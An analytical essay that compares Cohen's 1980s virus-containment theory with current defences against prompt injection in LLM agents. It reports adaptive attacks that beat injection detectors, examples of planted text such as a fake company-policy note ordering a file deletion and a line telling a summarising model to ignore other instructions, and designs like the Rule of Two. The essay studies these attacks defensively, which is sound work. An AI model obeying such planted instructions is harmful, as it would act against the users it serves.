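In July 1984, Cohen demonstrated a virus on a Univac 1108 whose system restricted information flow, but only to protect secrets. He had never used an 1108, the programmer who helped him had not used one in five years, and they had 26 hours of computer time. The virus was about 255 lines long and took about 20 seconds to infect each file, one at a time, so the ten or so onlookers could easily follow its progress. Because the machine had a single terminal and no ordinary users, the demonstration does not show how fast such a virus would spread. It does confirm that a virus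 can move to higher security levels without breaking a Bell–LaPadula rule.

On such a system, the person with the lowest clearance can infect the most people. Cohen draws the odd conclusion that an organisation's most trusted programmers would have to be the people with the least clearance. The most trusted programmers are those whose programs the most people may run, and under the Bell–LaPadula rules only programs from the lowest level can be run by everyone.

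### Removing sharing

A virus cannot cross a boundary that no information crosses. Cohen calls a system with such boundaries isolationist, and compares it to giving each group of users its own computer. A virus can still take over the entire partition where it starts. Isolationism gives complete protection between partitions, but users in one partition cannot benefit from work done in another. It is the only one of his restrictions that a system can enforce exactly.

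Designers can isolate programs unintentionally by using one set of levels for both secrecy and trust. The strict Biba rules forbid all the reading and writing between different levels that the Bell–LaPadula rules allow, so a program can read and write only files at its own level.

If one set of divisions is finer than the other, some sharing becomes possible, but a virus can spread in the same direction as the shared information. Suppose that Secret and Unclassified each contain two integrity levels, and that everything Secret has higher integrity than everything Unclassified. Nothing passes between Secret and Unclassified, for the reason just given. Within Secret, the secrecy rules impose no limit, so a virus can spread from the higher integrity level to the lower one. If the secrecy levels are finer instead, a virus can spread only from lower to higher secrecy within a single integrity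 level.

With identical divisions, nobody can write a program for use throughout the system. Cohen regarded this as a serious defect. As a remedy, he suggested that testing and verification should be able to raise a program to a higher integrity level, just as organisations already declassify or encrypt secret documents so that people with lower clearance may handle them.

Military systems often divide users into compartments instead, according to what each person needs for the job. The compartments stay isolated as long as each user works in only one at a time. In the systems of the 1980s, many users had several open at once, and a virus could cross between compartments through any of these users.

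### Limiting transitivity

A system can also allow sharing but limit how far shared information may travel. Cohen's flow-distance rule does this by giving each piece of information a distance, which starts at 0. When one user shares information with another, its distance goes up by 1. When a program combines several inputs, its output takes the highest of their distances. Information whose distance exceeds a fixed threshold becomes unusable.

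With a threshold of 2, Ann's game fares as follows on its way along the chain.

| User | Distance of the game | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | yes |
| Ben | 1 | yes |
| Cara | 2 | yes |
| Dan | 3 | no |

The rule still applies when the virus spreads to another program. When Cara runs the game, the running process has distance 2. If the virus then copies itself into Cara's own calendar program, the altered calendar also has distance 2, and it would have distance 3 if it reached Dan.

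The rule depends only on how many times information has been handed over, so it keeps a harmless game of Ann's from Dan but lets a virus that Cara writes reach him at distance 1. If Ann can send files to Dan directly, her virus also reaches him at distance 1. Cohen concedes that infection always remains possible where every pair of users has a direct path. A limit on distance then helps only to the extent that users leave some of those paths unused.

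A threshold of 1 has a clearer purpose. Cara can use what Ben wrote but nothing that Ben received from somebody else, so she can trust Ben without worrying about whether he was wrong to trust Ann. A system that restricts sharing but not transitivity lacks this protection. Bishop describes such a system, a high-security design called LOCK, in which each user specifies whose procedures they trust and the system checks this before running a procedure. If a virus gets into a trusted user's procedures, it can spread to everyone who trusts that user.

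Cohen's other rule replaces the number with a list. The flow list of an item names every user who has had any effect on it. When a program produces an output, the output's list is the union of the lists of all the inputs, plus the user who ran the program. Access then depends on a logical expression about the names. In Cohen's example, user A may read only information that satisfies

(B and C) or (B and D).

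Anything that only B, only C or only D has touched fails the test. If C writes a program and B then checks it, the list becomes {B, C} and A may use it. Cohen offers this as a way to make B certify whatever C or D passes to A.

Flow lists can express many other policies, including the distance rule and Biba's levels, but they do not record the order in which users affected an item. In the example, if B approves the program and C then adds a virus to it, the list is still {B, C} and A may still read the result. The expression also lets through an item that a fifth user, E, has altered, unless the designer adds "and not E". Cohen mentions a more general scheme, the flow sequence, which would let A require that nobody changed the program after B's check, but he gives no worked example.

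Cohen wrote a few years later that nobody had yet found a practical use for limited transitivity. This judgement looks too harsh if certification counts as a use. Sandhu gives the example of secret information that may become public only after a program removes the sensitive parts. Information may flow from Secret to the sanitising program and from there to Unclassified, but never directly from Secret to Unclassified. This limit on transitivity has a clear purpose, and Sandhu notes that security engineers had mechanisms for enforcing it, called type enforcement and assured pipelines. They treated such cases as exceptions to the usual lattice rules, under which information that may flow indirectly between two levels may also flow directly.

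### Limiting what received information can do

The remaining option allows sharing and transitivity but restricts what a recipient can do with the information. In the extreme case, no program can be altered and no information can affect a decision. Cohen calls this "fixed first order functionality", and his example is a system that can only display a file. A virus sent to a user of such a system would just appear on the screen as text. The system would be unsuitable for writing programs, but Cohen thought it might suit a fixed database or a mail system, provided that nothing could pass from the mail to other applications except through the person reading it.

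Even displaying a file can be harmful. Some terminals of the period responded to special character sequences by sending part of the text on their screen back to the computer. Bishop warns that such a terminal can issue a virus's commands in its user's name. The display function itself modifies nothing, as Cohen says, but the terminal interprets what it receives. A designer who relies on limited functions therefore has to examine every component that interprets the text along its path.

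A fixed interpreter does not protect against viruses if the language it interprets is general. Nobody can alter a processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out machine language, but machine-language viruses still infect other machine-language programs. Cohen makes the same point about Basic and LISP. By about 1990 he knew of viruses in spreadsheets, editor macros and electronic mail, whose users would not have thought they were running programs.

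Cohen left open whether a system with more than the fixed functions of the display-only system, but short of full generality, could rule out infection. He knew that infection requires certain functions, such as writing, and that any useful program also needs to write. He did establish an upper bound on how far a virus can spread in a limited system. A general system can do everything a limited one can, so the virus spreads no further than it would in a general system with the same paths.

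Cohen's paper at one point equates general interpretation with Turing capability, the power to carry out any computation that an algorithm can describe. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998) argue in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* that this is the wrong criterion. A program can print its own text using a plain sequence of statements with no loops or recursion, so a language could permit self-copying without being Turing-complete. A language could also be Turing-complete but prevent self-copying, if its programs were unable to output some of the symbols in which they are written. Removing loops from a language therefore does not make it safe. A designer needs to restrict the ability to produce or alter something that will later run.

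### Does cautious tracking end in isolation?

Of these options, Cohen judged only the combination of limited sharing and limited transitivity to be of practical interest. He then argued that no system can enforce it exactly with a reasonable amount of computation.

Enforcing a flow rule exactly means knowing which inputs really influenced which outputs. Consider a program with this line, in which F is a logical formula about the input x:

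```
if F(x) is true, copy Ann's file into the report
```

Ann's file can influence the report only if some input makes F true. Finding out whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method. Cohen cites earlier results that marking information flow precisely is NP-complete, and adds that storing the marks takes a lot of space.

A practical system therefore makes a cautious guess. As Sandhu explains, when designers do not know what a program does, they must assume the worst case, that everything the program reads flows into everything it writes. If Cara's editor opens one untrusted page, the system marks the notes she saves afterwards as untrusted, even if she copied nothing from the page. The unnecessary mark then spreads to any program that reads the notes and to whatever that program writes.

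Cohen concluded that such a system keeps becoming less useful for sharing until it is completely isolationist or all its estimates are precise. Making precise estimates without isolation would require solving an NP-complete problem, so any computationally feasible system "must tend towards isolationism".

The premise about caution is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Under the strict Biba rules, labels do not change. A trusted program may never read an untrusted file, even a harmless one, so the rules are imprecise. Untrusted programs may always read trusted files, so the system is not isolated. Cohen's two alternatives leave out this kind of stable system. People can still cause drift themselves, because anyone who needs an untrusted file has to do that work in an untrusted program, and the results stay untrusted.

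Cohen's description fits systems in which labels follow the data, such as Biba's low-water mark, the flow-distance rule and flow lists. Under these rules a label can get worse but cannot improve. This affects only files and processes that keep taking in data from mixed sources, such as Cara's notes or a process that runs for months. A program file that nobody writes to keeps its original label, and a new process can start with a clean one. How much of the system degrades depends on how much of its work passes through long-lived files that are edited often.

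NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest cases. If the only functions are copying a file and appending one file to another, exact tracking is easy, because the origins of the result are the origins of its parts. Limiting generality, which Cohen treats as a separate option, can therefore make limits on transitivity easier to enforce.

Cohen himself suggested the most direct answer to the drift, which is to raise the integrity of information after testing or verifying it. Later writers call this endorsement. Suppose a system wrongly marks 20 useful files a day as untrusted. The backlog grows by five a day if reviewers clear 15 and holds steady if they clear 20. Reviewers can hold it steady without making the labelling more precise or solving an NP-complete problem. Whether the system tightens therefore depends on how much reviewing its owners will pay for.

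Bishop's survey describes several designs that build in such a step:

- W. E. Boebert and Richard Kain proposed that a newly compiled program should count as data, which the machine will not run, until a fixed series of recorded events turns it into an executable. Nobody can modify it after that.
- Duff suggested a looser version for Unix, in which users may alter an executable but doing so turns it back into data, so that it needs certifying again.
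- Maria Pozzo and Terence Gray graded programs from 0, for unsigned, up to a top rating for software that is both signed and formally verified. To run anything below a chosen rating, a user had to give a special "run-untrusted" command. They implemented this on a distributed operating system called LOCUS.

Duff's version deals with the weakness in Cohen's flow list because the program loses B's approval if C changes it.

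Endorsement takes labour and also weakens security. Reviewers must judge whether a program is safe, and no procedure can do this correctly in every case, although they can refuse any program they cannot verify. A virus that gets past them can reach whatever a trusted program can. Bishop observes that working systems depend heavily on exceptions for trusted people and programs, that these exceptions let viruses spread faster, and that little can be done if a trusted person or program abuses the privilege. He also recalls Ken Thompson's doctored compiler, whose backdoor a reviewer reading only source code would have missed.

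The labour is considerable too. Cohen later looked at change control, in which someone other than the programmer must approve each change before it goes into use. The few organisations that did this properly told him they needed two change-control experts for every programmer, which triples the cost of programming. Urgent repairs also have to wait their turn for approval.

### Cohen's doubts and his later defence

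The 1987 paper describes isolationism as the only provably safe policy then available. In its closing pages, Cohen writes that the goals of sharing and of security against viruses may be so directly opposed that they cannot coexist in a general-purpose system with several security levels. This is much more pessimistic than a recommendation to restrict information flow. It also depends on the claim that cautious systems must end in isolation. If reviewers can prevent that, sharing and protection can coexist, but with serious drawbacks and some remaining risk from the reviewers' mistakes.

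By about 1990 Cohen had settled on a mixture of methods. He still favoured limiting sharing where feasible, by arranging a network so that information moves from some groups of users to others but never back. A virus then reaches only the groups downstream of its source. He thought that most people had no use for the general-purpose features of their software and that removing them would help a great deal, but almost every database, spreadsheet and mail program on the market included them.

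Cohen supplemented flow control with change control, backups and a tool called an integrity shell. The shell stores a cryptographic checksum of each program, a short value computed from the program's contents. An attacker cannot feasibly alter the program without changing its checksum. Just before a program runs, the shell recomputes the checksum. If it differs from the stored one, the shell can refuse to run the program or restore a clean copy from a backup.

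Suppose Ben uses such a shell and has accepted Ann's infected game as genuine. Each time he plays it, the virus can alter another of his programs. But when Ben next starts an altered program, the shell detects the mismatch and stops the program before the virus can run. The virus can still damage Ben's files, and it can reach Cara if Ben gives her the game, but it cannot spread through the programs it has altered. The shell therefore has nearly the same effect as a flow-distance limit, without tracking where any information came from.

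A check at the moment of use would catch a virus that periodic scans can miss. Bishop mentions one for personal computers that infected a file and then restored the original before the next scan. He also notes that checksums work only if the program is clean when the shell first records it, the virus cannot forge the stored values, and the checking software is itself uninfected. At Dartmouth College in February 1989, a user ran a virus detector called Interferon twice on a Macintosh. The detector became infected on the first run and infected the files on the disk on the second.

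An integrity shell only has to decide whether a program has changed, which a computer can always do, and not whether the program is a virus. The shell cannot determine whether anyone wanted the change, so the user or a rule set in advance has to supply that information. Cohen warned elsewhere that people who are asked too many questions of this kind start accepting the default answer to all of them.

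Backups help when everything else fails, but a virus that waited long enough before doing damage will be on the backups too. Some organisations cleaned a virus off their networks every week for a year or more and kept getting it back from old disks and tapes. Cohen considered the full combination of defences very sound, but reported that few organisations were willing to pay for it and that most gave up some protection to save time, storage or money.

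## Whether undecidability is a reason to prefer restriction

Several writers on language models start from the claim that no detector is perfect and conclude that designers should restrict what untrusted content can do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) gives a short version. No algorithm can decide what arbitrary programs will do, so a designer must either restrict what the programs can express or accept a check that makes mistakes. Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

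1. No detector is perfect.
2. An attacker who adapts will find the detector's errors.
3. A single success is costly.
4. Restriction does not depend on recognising the attack.

The undecidability proofs support only the first premise of the argument that designers should restrict information flow. The rest of the argument depends on how attackers behave, what an agent can do, and what drawbacks a restriction has.

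### How often a detector must be wrong

The proofs show that every detector gets at least one case wrong, but not how often it errs. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that a detector may still be right nearly all the time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* concedes the same about its own theorem, under which a guardrail makes infinitely many errors. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate and does not determine how likely or how harmful a successful attack is. A detector that erred on exactly one program of each length would make infinitely many errors, but it would be wrong about only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long.

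The finite memory of real machines is little help in practice, because running a program until it stops or repeats a state can take far too long. Evans's example is a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which is tiny by modern standards. Its 131,072 bits have 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Theory doesn't determine the error rate, so the first premise needs measurements. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had visited since September 2025. The table below shows how three of the detectors performed on the HTML versions of the test pages. Its last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

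| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for this task | 1.35% | about 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked to classify the page | 14.3% | about 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked to classify the page | 4.0% | about 20% |

The true miss rates are probably higher. An existing classifier and a set of search patterns selected the candidate pages, and three language models then voted on which ones contained injections, so the benchmark could not include an attack that all of these tools overlooked. The first premise is therefore true of current detectors, but a miss rate of 2 per cent is much lower than the word "undecidable" might suggest.

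### Attackers who adapt

A detector that misses only 2 per cent of known attacks may do much worse against an attacker who is trying to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests. Many earlier tests had replayed fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working, and builds new candidates from the best ones.

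They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to adjust the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results. In search, a language model rewrites the best candidates so far. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

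Four of the 12 were separate detector models. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection* (2025), lists the success rates from the paper's chart:

| Detector | Fixed or weak attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 90% |

Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. One note that got through said that a new company policy required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to log the change by deleting a certain file. The note reads like office routine, so a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many genuine notes.

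Another defence, MELON, tries to avoid judging the wording by running the model a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the calls must have come from the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. Given a description, the attacker added a line telling any model that was only summarising to ignore the other instructions, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

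These attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. The search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power. Someone who hides text in a web page may learn only whether the stolen data arrived. However, an attacker can often buy or download the same detector and practise on it. The competition entrants had limited information and feedback, yet they collectively beat every defence on a subset of the tests. The automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the same subset.

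A more serious objection is that models have improved since then. By autumn 2026, attacks from a large public competition worked less than 1 per cent of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reflected real resistance. Their attacker consisted of 16 agents in teams of two. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, it tried to make an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure.

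With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, six of the seven target models resisted in 10 or fewer of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the seventh target, resisted in 66, or in 87 counting only the first 150 attempts. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 over the first 150 attempts. So the second premise depends on the attacker having a model about as capable as the target, or making many attempts.

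This test makes the targets look weaker than they would be in use. The planted requests were harmless, so they gave a model fewer signs of an attack, and the Gemini models ran without Google's separate detectors. In a smaller comparison with those detectors on, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Other results from 2026 also show that attacks work better when adapted to their target. Chen and colleagues used the target agent's responses to rewrite injections that had worked on a few per cent of tasks, and raised their average success rate to 79 per cent. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) examines detectors for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. An attacker who knows the detector and optimises against it can push its detection rate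 close to zero, while harmless prompts that look malicious set off false alarms.

### A 99 per cent detector and 1,000 attempts

Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Suppose a detector stops 99 per cent of attacks and an attacker makes 1,000 varied attempts. If the detector's errors are independent, about 10 attempts get through, and the chance that at least one does is

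1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. If the detector stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts, that chance would be only about 9.5 per cent in 1,000 attempts.

The detector's errors are unlikely to be independent, though, which can help either side. If the attempts are all small variations on one idea, the detector may catch all of them or none, so the chance that any succeeds could be as low as 1 per cent. But an attacker can also vary the text until one version works, which takes 100 attempts on average, and then send that version to everyone else. If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same text, about 901 of the 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 10.

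Kurakin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by reusing strategies that worked. When the attacker began with no stored strategies and saved none, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35 of the 100 scenarios over the first 150 attempts. When the attacker could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios, the model resisted in 5.

Defenders can learn from successful attacks too. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025 that the company had prioritized systems to quickly identify and block attack campaigns. Willison likes this approach because a central service can monitor all its users for new attacks. In the example, if the defender blocks a successful text after it has worked 50 times, and the attacker must then search again, about 330 attempts succeed. If the defender blocks it after five successes, about 48 do. A faster response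 therefore greatly reduces the number of successful attacks even if the detector is no more accurate, but it still comes too late for the first victims.

Whether one successful attack does serious harm depends on what the agent can do. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, write that a 5 per cent success rate is not reassuring when a single success can steal credentials or corrupt experimental results. That is fair for a laboratory assistant with access to both, but much less convincing for a shopping assistant that can only recommend products. The third premise was easier to defend for viruses, because one infected program could spread to everyone downstream of it, whereas a single injected email usually affects one agent.

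### What restriction refuses

Evans describes a way to stop a virus without recognising it. The system redirects everything a program writes to a temporary copy of the files and deletes the copy when the program ends. This stops any virus, even one designed to contradict a detector, from infecting a real file, but it also stops a word processor from saving a letter.

A less drastic restriction would block only harmful flows, which requires knowing where information goes. Doing this exactly is undecidable for general programs, by the same kind of argument as for viruses. Let P be any program, and consider:

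```
run P
copy Ann's file into the report
```

Ann's file reaches the report only if P finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the file reaches the report could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. A cautious tool avoids the problem by assuming that the second line may run, so it never misses a flow.

Undecidability gives no reason to prefer restriction to detection. Neither can be done exactly, but both are easy if they may refuse more than necessary. A detector, for example, can be as cautious as restriction by flagging every program, so it is useful to compare what each refuses.

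In the email assistant example, a detector that must never miss an attack has to block any email that might be one. Because an attack can look as ordinary as the note about deleting a calendar file, the detector would have to block most mail from strangers. A restriction can let the assistant read and summarise all of this mail, and refuse only certain actions, such as sending a message to an address found in an email. It will also refuse some honest requests, for instance when the user asks the assistant to write to a conference organiser whose address is in the invitation.

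This is a good argument for preferring restriction to a detector that must never miss an attack. Real detectors miss some attacks, and so refuse far less. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection and an agent reads 100,000 pages. At its measured rates, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,350 harmless pages, or 14 false alarms for every attack caught. The user would lose about 1.4 per cent of the harmless pages, whatever the task. A restriction doesn't affect tasks that never need the forbidden flow, but it blocks every task that needs it. Whether the bad flags or the blocked tasks are worse depends on the work people give the agent.

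Somebody also has to decide what to restrict, and they can get it wrong. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and a 200,000-line proof that it enforced a given information-flow policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that a program could infer secrets from small differences in execution time, which the proof had not covered. The fourth premise is therefore true in a limited sense, because restriction doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack but does require them to anticipate its path and the harm it could do.

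Bhattarai and Vu admit that deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe involves undecidable problems, so they propose enforcing conservative rules written by people, with explicit and recorded exceptions. Ordinary code can easily check whether a message is going to an approved address, but the people who wrote the list of approved addresses have to judge whether it is sensible.

Exceptions to a restriction can make filtering necessary again. Glukhov and colleagues propose access rules for systems built from language models, but say that the rules alone would limit practical use by blocking too much information. They would therefore make exceptions for information that fits one of a fixed set of templates, such as a summary saying that a named sender requests a meeting at a given date and time. The fixed wording is easy to check, but the blanks still hold whatever the sender supplied, so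 a designer must also limit what can go in them.

### What happened with viruses

Antivirus scanners became a common defence despite Cohen's proof. Evans notes that their makers accept some errors, balancing false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective*, report on six years of incidents among several hundred thousand PCs. They worked at IBM, which made antivirus software. They found that good scanners and a central team to handle incidents greatly reduced the number of an organisation's machines that each incident affected. Well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs.

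A scanner could succeed without being perfect because a virus has to keep spreading to survive. In their model, a virus dies out if people find and clean infected machines faster than those machines infect others. For example, if each infected PC infects one other a month and people clean an infected PC after three weeks on average, the virus will disappear, even though the scanners miss it for weeks at a time.

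Most prompt injections do not copy themselves, so this reasoning does not show that they have a comparable weakness. Detecting an injection after an agent has sent a private message to an attacker does not undo the disclosure.

Scanners had less effect on the world as a whole. White, Kephart and Chess found that changes in computers explained most of the rise and fall of particular viruses. The Brain virus spread from machines that people started from a floppy disk. It became rare once most PCs started from a hard disk, a change that resembled an accidental restriction on sharing. File-infecting viruses declined after Windows 3.0 and 3.1 became popular. Windows acted like an accidental detector because it often failed to start on an infected machine, and users had to remove the virus to get back to work.

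Deliberate restriction became common later, especially on phones. A sandbox confines an app to its own files, code signing blocks programs without an approved signature, and permissions require an app to ask before it uses contacts or the camera, for example. These correspond roughly to Cohen's isolation, to endorsement, and to limited function. Willison thinks the fight against viruses has gone much better on mobile platforms because they tightly restrict what software can do. He gives no figures, and app stores also screen the programs they offer, so this is not evidence that restriction works without detection. Still, phones show that people will accept quite strict limits on software if it remains useful.

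Agents are harder to restrict in this way than a torch app, whose maker can say in advance that it needs only the camera's flash. An agent's needs change with every request, as Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) emphasise in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs into spreadsheets and report an issue in a named software repository. The PDFs should influence the spreadsheets and perhaps the text of the report, but not the choice of repository. A permission to create issues would be too broad, because hidden text in a PDF could redirect the report to an attacker's repository.

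Agents are also harder to protect with a scanner. Users can often do without a suspicious program that a scanner has quarantined, but an assistant that can't open the user's mail is not much use.

### Firm boundaries or several imperfect layers

Bhattarai and Vu argue that deterministic boundaries are necessary. In their design, the language model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and code that uses no language model allows or denies each one. The code also checks labels on data, and the component that reads untrusted documents cannot run privileged tools itself. They say that even a perfectly aligned model would need these boundaries, because it cannot verify where a piece of text came from.

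Bhattarai and Vu support this with a theorem that any way of telling commands from data by content alone can be fooled "with non-zero probability". The proof is only a sketch, and the probability could be as small as one in a billion. Like undecidability, the theorem shows that a learned defence offers no guarantee, but not that it fails often enough to matter. Bhattarai and Vu also acknowledge that, under their own boundaries, a user who may send emails can still send harmful ones, and they call the boundaries one essential layer among several. They aim to block fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions and lose less than 10 per cent of task success, but these are targets, not results.

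Willison reaches a similar position, more from experience than from theory. He worries that stacking several imperfect protections, known as "defence in depth", creates a false sense of security when determined attackers have time to look for a way through. He recommends Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. He adds that an agent with no private data may still do harm if it reads untrusted content and can change things.

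Defenders of layered protection reply that no single measure has to be perfect. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should use a full set of defences rather than rely on hardening the model alone. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. *The Two Boundaries* does not dismiss defence in depth either.

Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. But an attacker will look for text that gets past all three, and the failure of combined detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests suggests that such text is not hard to find. Layers of different kinds should fail together less often. For example, a persuasive email may get past a detector and mislead the model, but its wording has no effect on code that checks an address against a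 list.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's layered defenses for its Atlas browser included a restriction, a mode in which the agent works without the user's login details. The camps still disagree about agents that read untrusted content, hold private data and can send things out. A model trained to resist attacks and a decent detector are probably enough for an agent that only answers questions from public web pages, since a successful attack can do little more than produce a bad answer. But the tests on 2026 models give no good reason to leave detection as the last safeguard for an agent that can empty a mailbox.

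### How much of this comes from Cohen

In one documented link to Cohen, Glukhov and colleagues cite his 1987 paper when they say that checking what programs do is difficult in practice as well as in theory. They then recommend access control, so they move from undecidability to restriction much as the argument in the four premises does. But they cite Cohen only on that difficulty. For the restrictions they draw on Bell and LaPadula and on Biba, and they do not use Cohen's three options of limiting sharing, transitivity or function. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, later co-wrote *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which proposes a well-known agent design based on restriction, but a shared author is weak evidence that Cohen's argument influenced it.

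Other work on restricting agents draws on older sources. Bhattarai and Vu cite Denning's lattice paper, James Anderson's 1972 idea of a "reference monitor" that checks every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out principles such as giving each program only the privileges it needs. Zheng and colleagues also cite Denning's paper and Saltzer and Schroeder's. Neither of these agent papers cites Cohen, whose work on containment also built on the security models of the 1970s. The resemblance between his reasoning and theirs is therefore better described as parallel reasoning from shared sources than as his influence on them.

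## Keeping the model that acts away from the text it cannot trust

The simplest restrictions limit which powers one agent may combine. They don't track individual pieces of data, so a developer can apply them by checking the agent's list of tools.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that are dangerous together:

- access to the user's private data
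- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that brings an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it out.

Suppose an assistant can read a mailbox and open web pages but cannot send email. It can still leak data, because opening a page sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain data. A planted email could tell the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site with the user's account number at the end of the address. Displaying an image can leak data in the same way, because the software has to fetch the image from a server. The mailbox alone contains both private data and strangers' text, so an assistant that can also send data out has all three parts of the trifecta.

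Willison describes a real case in which a tool connected agents to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The tool could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Vendors usually fix such holes in their own products by blocking the way data gets out. People who connect tools from several sources have nobody to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid combining these three abilities entirely.

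The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the developer blocks images and links and limits the assistant to approved web addresses, but still lets it tidy the mailbox. A planted email can then make the assistant delete messages, or move a fraud warning from the bank into a folder that the user never opens. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and welcomes a rule that addresses it.

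### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines its three properties as follows:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, the limit of two applies within each session. An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with an empty context should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. The rule also covers deleting mail, a harm that the trifecta leaves out, because deletion changes state.

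An assistant that reads mail and browses can satisfy the rule in three ways, but each leaves some risk.

| Property removed | What the assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads only mail and pages from trusted sources | A trusted friend forwards a malicious message |
| B | Browses with no mailbox and no logged-in accounts | A web page makes it submit spam through a form |
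| C | Reads everything, but a person approves each change or message | It gives the user a false summary, or the user approves without reading |

Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe", including A with C, the pair that Willison objects to. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule easier to defend but much stricter. A mailbox is a sensitive system, so an agent that only reads mail from strangers and deletes spam has all three properties.

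Meta's own example is looser than this, treating an email assistant as lacking C if it sends new messages only to trusted recipients. This stops the assistant from mailing secrets to an attacker. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a planted email could still make an assistant ask the user's coworker to approve something that affects security.

In Cohen's terms, both rules limit sharing, because they remove a path into or out of the agent regardless of what would travel along it. They also have the weakness he found in systems that limit sharing but not transitivity, since the forwarded message reaches the assistant through a trusted sender. The same can happen between agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) notes that the Rule of Two checks one agent at a time, so a team can break it even if every member complies. The paper's version for teams traces everywhere that untrusted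 text or private data can spread, and flags any agent that can receive both and can change state.

### Removing a power partway through

An agent can also lose a power during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access.

The timing matters, as Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows with computer-checked proofs. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent would not also leak. Take an agent that reads a stranger's email and then a secret, and that at some point gives up its tool for sending messages:

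- If it gives up the tool after reading both, planted text can send the secret first.
- If it gives up the tool between the two, planted text can send private data that was already in memory.
- If it gives up the tool before reading the email, planted text can send nothing.

Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if it loses every tool that an injection could call when it first reads untrusted text, and never gets those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model follows an injection does not depend on secrets or on the system's responses.

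The drawback of this protection is that an agent can no longer reply to an email after reading it. In the GitHub case, the restriction would block the attacker's proposed change, but also a genuine fix for the bug that the agent had just read about. Dongol's criterion does not measure this loss because the reference agent loses the same tools, so even a system that refused every action would satisfy it.

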